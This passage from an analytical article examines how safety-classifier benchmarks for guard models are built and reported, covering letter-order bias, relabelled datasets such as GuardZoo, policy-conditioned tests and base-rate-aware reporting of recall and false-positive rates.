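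Another of Hu's experiments shows how a stable ranking can lack validity. Hu swapped the letters on three benchmarks, so that (A) meant don't flag and (B) meant flag. On Ethics, OLMo went from wrongly flagging 3% of harmless items to wrongly flagging 73%, and from missing 80% of harmful ones to missing 2%. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy, averaged over XSTest, Ethics and WildGuard:

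| | Original letters | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 83% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 76% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 76% |

Llama goes from a distant last place to level with OLMo. Much of its apparent tendency to flag seems to have come from the question's layout. All seven benchmarks used the same layout, so dropping one could not have exposed the problem. Anything that affects every benchmark in the same way, such as a bias toward one letter, makes a ranking more stable without making it a better measure of harm detection.

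### One taxonomy for everything

Relabelling tackles the definitions themselves. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built a benchmark called GuardZoo from nine sources, including ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and R-Judge. It has 32,460 items, about half of them unsafe. They merged the sources' categories into 15, then labelled every item again in two steps:

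1. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each gave a verdict and a list of violated categories. If all three agreed on both, their answer became the label. This settled 20,133 items, or 62%.
2. Trained annotators from a data company decided the other 12,327, using definitions of the categories and examples from the original datasets.

Relabelling solves the problem of missing categories, since a phishing request from a dataset with no fraud category can now count as harmful. But the new taxonomy is close to a union of the harms covered by the nine sources. It includes "Controversial Topics & Politics" and "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior", and the operators of a news site or a tool for crime novelists would reject parts of both. A list of categories also doesn't define how mild an item can be and still count as harmful. For 62% of the items, GuardZoo sets that threshold wherever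 three companies' models happen to agree.

Mo and colleagues say that using models from three companies reduces the influence of any one company's training. This is plausible, but they don't test it. People decided only the items the models disagreed on, so a mistake shared by all three models would stay in the labels. The labels could also favour guards that learned from similar models. WildGuard, for instance, was trained on automatically generated labels.

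The risk is easiest to see in *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026), where Claude Sonnet 4 both helped label the data and was tested on it. It was one of three labellers, and people settled the hardest disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4 came out among the best models at finding every violation in a text. It may be a good model, but the design can't separate skill from agreement with labels it helped produce. For GuardZoo, a useful check would be to have people label a random sample of the 20,133 unanimous items and see whether the ranking of guards changes.

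The results suggest that much of what separates guards on a new set of labels is familiarity with its conventions. Mo and colleagues tested guards as released, and again after training them on GuardZoo's labels. They kept ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation out of the training data. These are F1 scores for telling safe from unsafe:

| | As released, seven sources | After training, same seven sources | After training, the two unseen sources |
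|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 25.2 | 89.9 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 69.9 | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 75.6 | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 80.2 | 91.3 | 36.9 |

As released, the nine guards in the comparison have scores ranging from 25 to 80. After Mo and colleagues retrained the eight they could, all eight scored between 89.8 and 91.4. The original gaps are therefore a poor measure of how well these models could learn to detect harm. They probably reflect how closely each guard's own policy and settings matched GuardZoo's.

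The published scores imply that about 59% of the items from the seven sources are unsafe, so flagging everything would get an F1 of about 74. Five of the nine released guards do worse than that. ShieldGemma-9B does slightly better, but its accuracy and F1 together imply that it flagged about 80% of the harmless items, compared with 4% in Hu's evaluation. Different items can hardly explain this gap, so the two projects probably ran the guard with different prompts or thresholds, which new labels don't fix either.

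The last column is the most instructive because the same labellers have now labelled ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation under the same taxonomy. If conflicting policies were the only obstacle, the trained guards should have done about as well on these two datasets as on the familiar sources. A lower base rate explains part of the drop in F1, but Qwen3Guard-8B's recall also fell, from at least 96% on the familiar sources to at most 35% on the new ones. Guards evidently learn what harmful items look like in a particular source, and relabelling doesn't remove the differences between sources.

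### Giving the guard the rules

Policy-conditioned evaluation allows definitions of harm to differ and tests whether a guard can apply the one it receives. The evaluator writes or collects a policy, labels items under it, and gives the guard both the policy and the item. Ideally, the evaluator then pairs the same item with a different policy that changes the correct verdict. If every item came with two policies that required opposite verdicts, a guard that ignored the policy would score exactly 50%, however well it recognised harm.

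*Poly-Guard* does the first part of this on a large scale. It draws on more than 150 policies from eight fields, including finance, law and social media, from which GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 rules. For each rule, a language model with weak safety training wrote content that broke it. A model then made small edits to turn each example into a harmless one on the same topic. Each item's label therefore follows from a specific written rule, if the models followed their instructions.

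The developers ran all 19 guards in their default configurations, without giving them the written policies, so the scores measure how well each guard's built-in policy matches the written ones. The match is often poor. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 65.9 on items based on the rules of online communities and 5.3 on items based on the EU AI Act. Half the items are harmful, so flagging every item would give an F1 of 66.7. On the EU AI Act items, 18 of the 19 guards scored below that.

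In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) put the policy in the model's input. They wrote 1,000 conversations and three policies for each, with about 21 rules per policy, and asked models to list exactly the rules that a conversation broke. In the simplest policies, each rule applies independently. The next level adds exceptions and conditions. For example, a rule about compiling information on a named person may not apply when the user is working to a deadline, and a different requirement replaces it. The hardest level restates the rules using concepts from an invented framework, so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training.

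The best of the 15 systems tested, GPT-5.5, found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. Exact matches are a harsh standard. If mistakes on different rules were independent, a model that judged 97% of rules correctly would get about 54% of 21-rule policies entirely right, and one that judged a little over 90% correctly would get about 13%. Still, the implied error rate per rule roughly triples between the first level and the third, although the structure of the rules is similar.

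Changing the policy brings back the problem of base rates. Dong and colleagues had models judge the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules. The rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults, while those for esports chat allow most of them. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the review rules and 0.51 under the chat rules. Dong and colleagues think models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them, which may well be true. But fewer texts break the more permissive rules, and precision falls when violations are rarer. A drop in the base rate from 45% to 25% would lower precision from 0.72 to 0.51 with no change in recall or false-positive rate.

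The clearest test on real content is Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, who labelled posts from the social network Bluesky under its own rules. They ran Llama Guard 4 with its usual taxonomy and again with Bluesky's policy, and compared it with Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it is based on. Their percentages for randomly chosen posts fit a sample of 988, of which 24 were harmful:

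| | Policy supplied | Harmful posts caught, of 24 | Harmless posts flagged, of 964 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 10 | 104 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 12 | 62 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 20 | 46 | 0.44 |

Bluesky's policy cut Llama Guard's false alarms by 40%. The two extra catches could easily be chance. But the general-purpose model applied the same policy much better, which suggests that safety training on one taxonomy made Llama Guard less flexible.

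*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem in existing image guards, which often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a model fine-tuned on one extreme of five policy levels labelled every image safe and scored 0% under the other four. Reinforcement learning on the same data generalised better.

These tests measure the ability to follow a policy, which differs from the ability to detect harm under a fixed one. A model could enforce a ban on emojis perfectly without knowing anything about harm, and Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DynaBench, for including that rule. A model can also detect harm well but follow a given policy poorly. In *UniGuard*, Qwen3Guard-0.6B has an F1 of 85.2 on WildGuardTest's prompts but 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench, where it has to check records of web agents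 against a given policy, though the unfamiliar format probably lowers the second score too. A company that rewrites its rules every month needs a guard that can follow a given policy, but a company whose rules match the guard's built-in taxonomy may not.

A written policy doesn't settle every case, either. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding Bluesky's detailed enforcement rules to its short label definitions roughly halved how often models flagged posts, so scores depend on how much of the policy the evaluator supplies. Two of the researchers also reviewed posts on which two models disagreed despite having the full policy, and judged which model had made the better decision. Agreement between the two researchers was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27.

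### How to report datasets that nobody has repaired

Most evaluators will keep using the existing datasets with their existing labels. They can still publish results that readers can interpret, by running the guard at one fixed setting on every dataset and reporting:

- the number of items and the base rate of each dataset
- recall and false-positive rate on each, with confidence intervals
- the F1 for flagging everything, next to the guard's own F1
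- the spread between datasets, next to any mean.

Here is that report for Llama Guard 3-8B at its default setting, using the F1 scores from the Qwen Team's table and the dataset sizes given earlier:

| Dataset | Prompts | Base rate | F1, flag everything | F1, guard | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 12.7% | 22.5 | 53.8 | Missing (37–100%) | Missing (0–25%) |
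| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 31.1% | 47.4 | 79.5 | Missing (66–100%) | Missing (0–23%) |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | 43.7% | 60.8 | 76.4 | Missing (62–100%) | Missing (0–48%) |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,964 | 53.9% | 70.0 | 76.4 | Missing (62–100%) | Missing (0–72%) |
| Aegis | 359 | 64.9% | 78.7 | 71.5 | Missing (56–86%) | Missing (0–100%) |
| HarmBench | 239 | 100% | 100 | 99.0 | 98% (95% interval 95–99%) | No harmless prompts |
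| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 100% | 100 | 99.5 | 99% (95% interval 95–100%) | No harmless prompts |

The ranges after "Missing" cover every value that fits the published F1 and the base rate, so they aren't confidence intervals. Recall is lowest when there are no false alarms, at F1 / (2 − F1). If recall can reach 100%, the false-positive rate is highest there, at (2/F1 − 2) / k, where k is the number of harmless prompts per harmful one. On ToxicChat, two guards suited to very different products could both have an F1 of 53.8. One would miss nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts and never raise a false alarm, while the other would catch every harmful prompt and block a quarter of the harmless ones.

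On the five datasets that include harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 has a mean F1 of 71.5, compared with 55.9 for flagging every prompt. Its F1 has a standard deviation of 10.3 across these datasets, so the prediction interval for a new dataset of this kind runs from about 40 to the maximum of 100.

Evaluators must count correct flags, false alarms and misses to calculate F1, but many publish only the F1. *UniGuard* omits these counts for eight standard prompt and response tests, although it adds a measure of how well the guard's confidence matches its accuracy. Hu's paper gives only average error rates for dedicated guards, but readers can calculate the rates for each benchmark from the released verdicts on individual items.

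Majumdar and colleagues published enough data to complete a row for Llama Guard 4 with its own taxonomy. On the random Bluesky posts, the base rate is 2.4%, recall is 42% (95% interval 24% to 61%) and the false-positive rate is 10.8% (9.0% to 12.9%). The guard gets an F1 of 14, compared with 4.7 for flagging every post. The interval for recall is wide because the sample has only 24 harmful posts, so a platform would need to label more of them to get a better estimate. The false-positive rate is already precise enough for most decisions.
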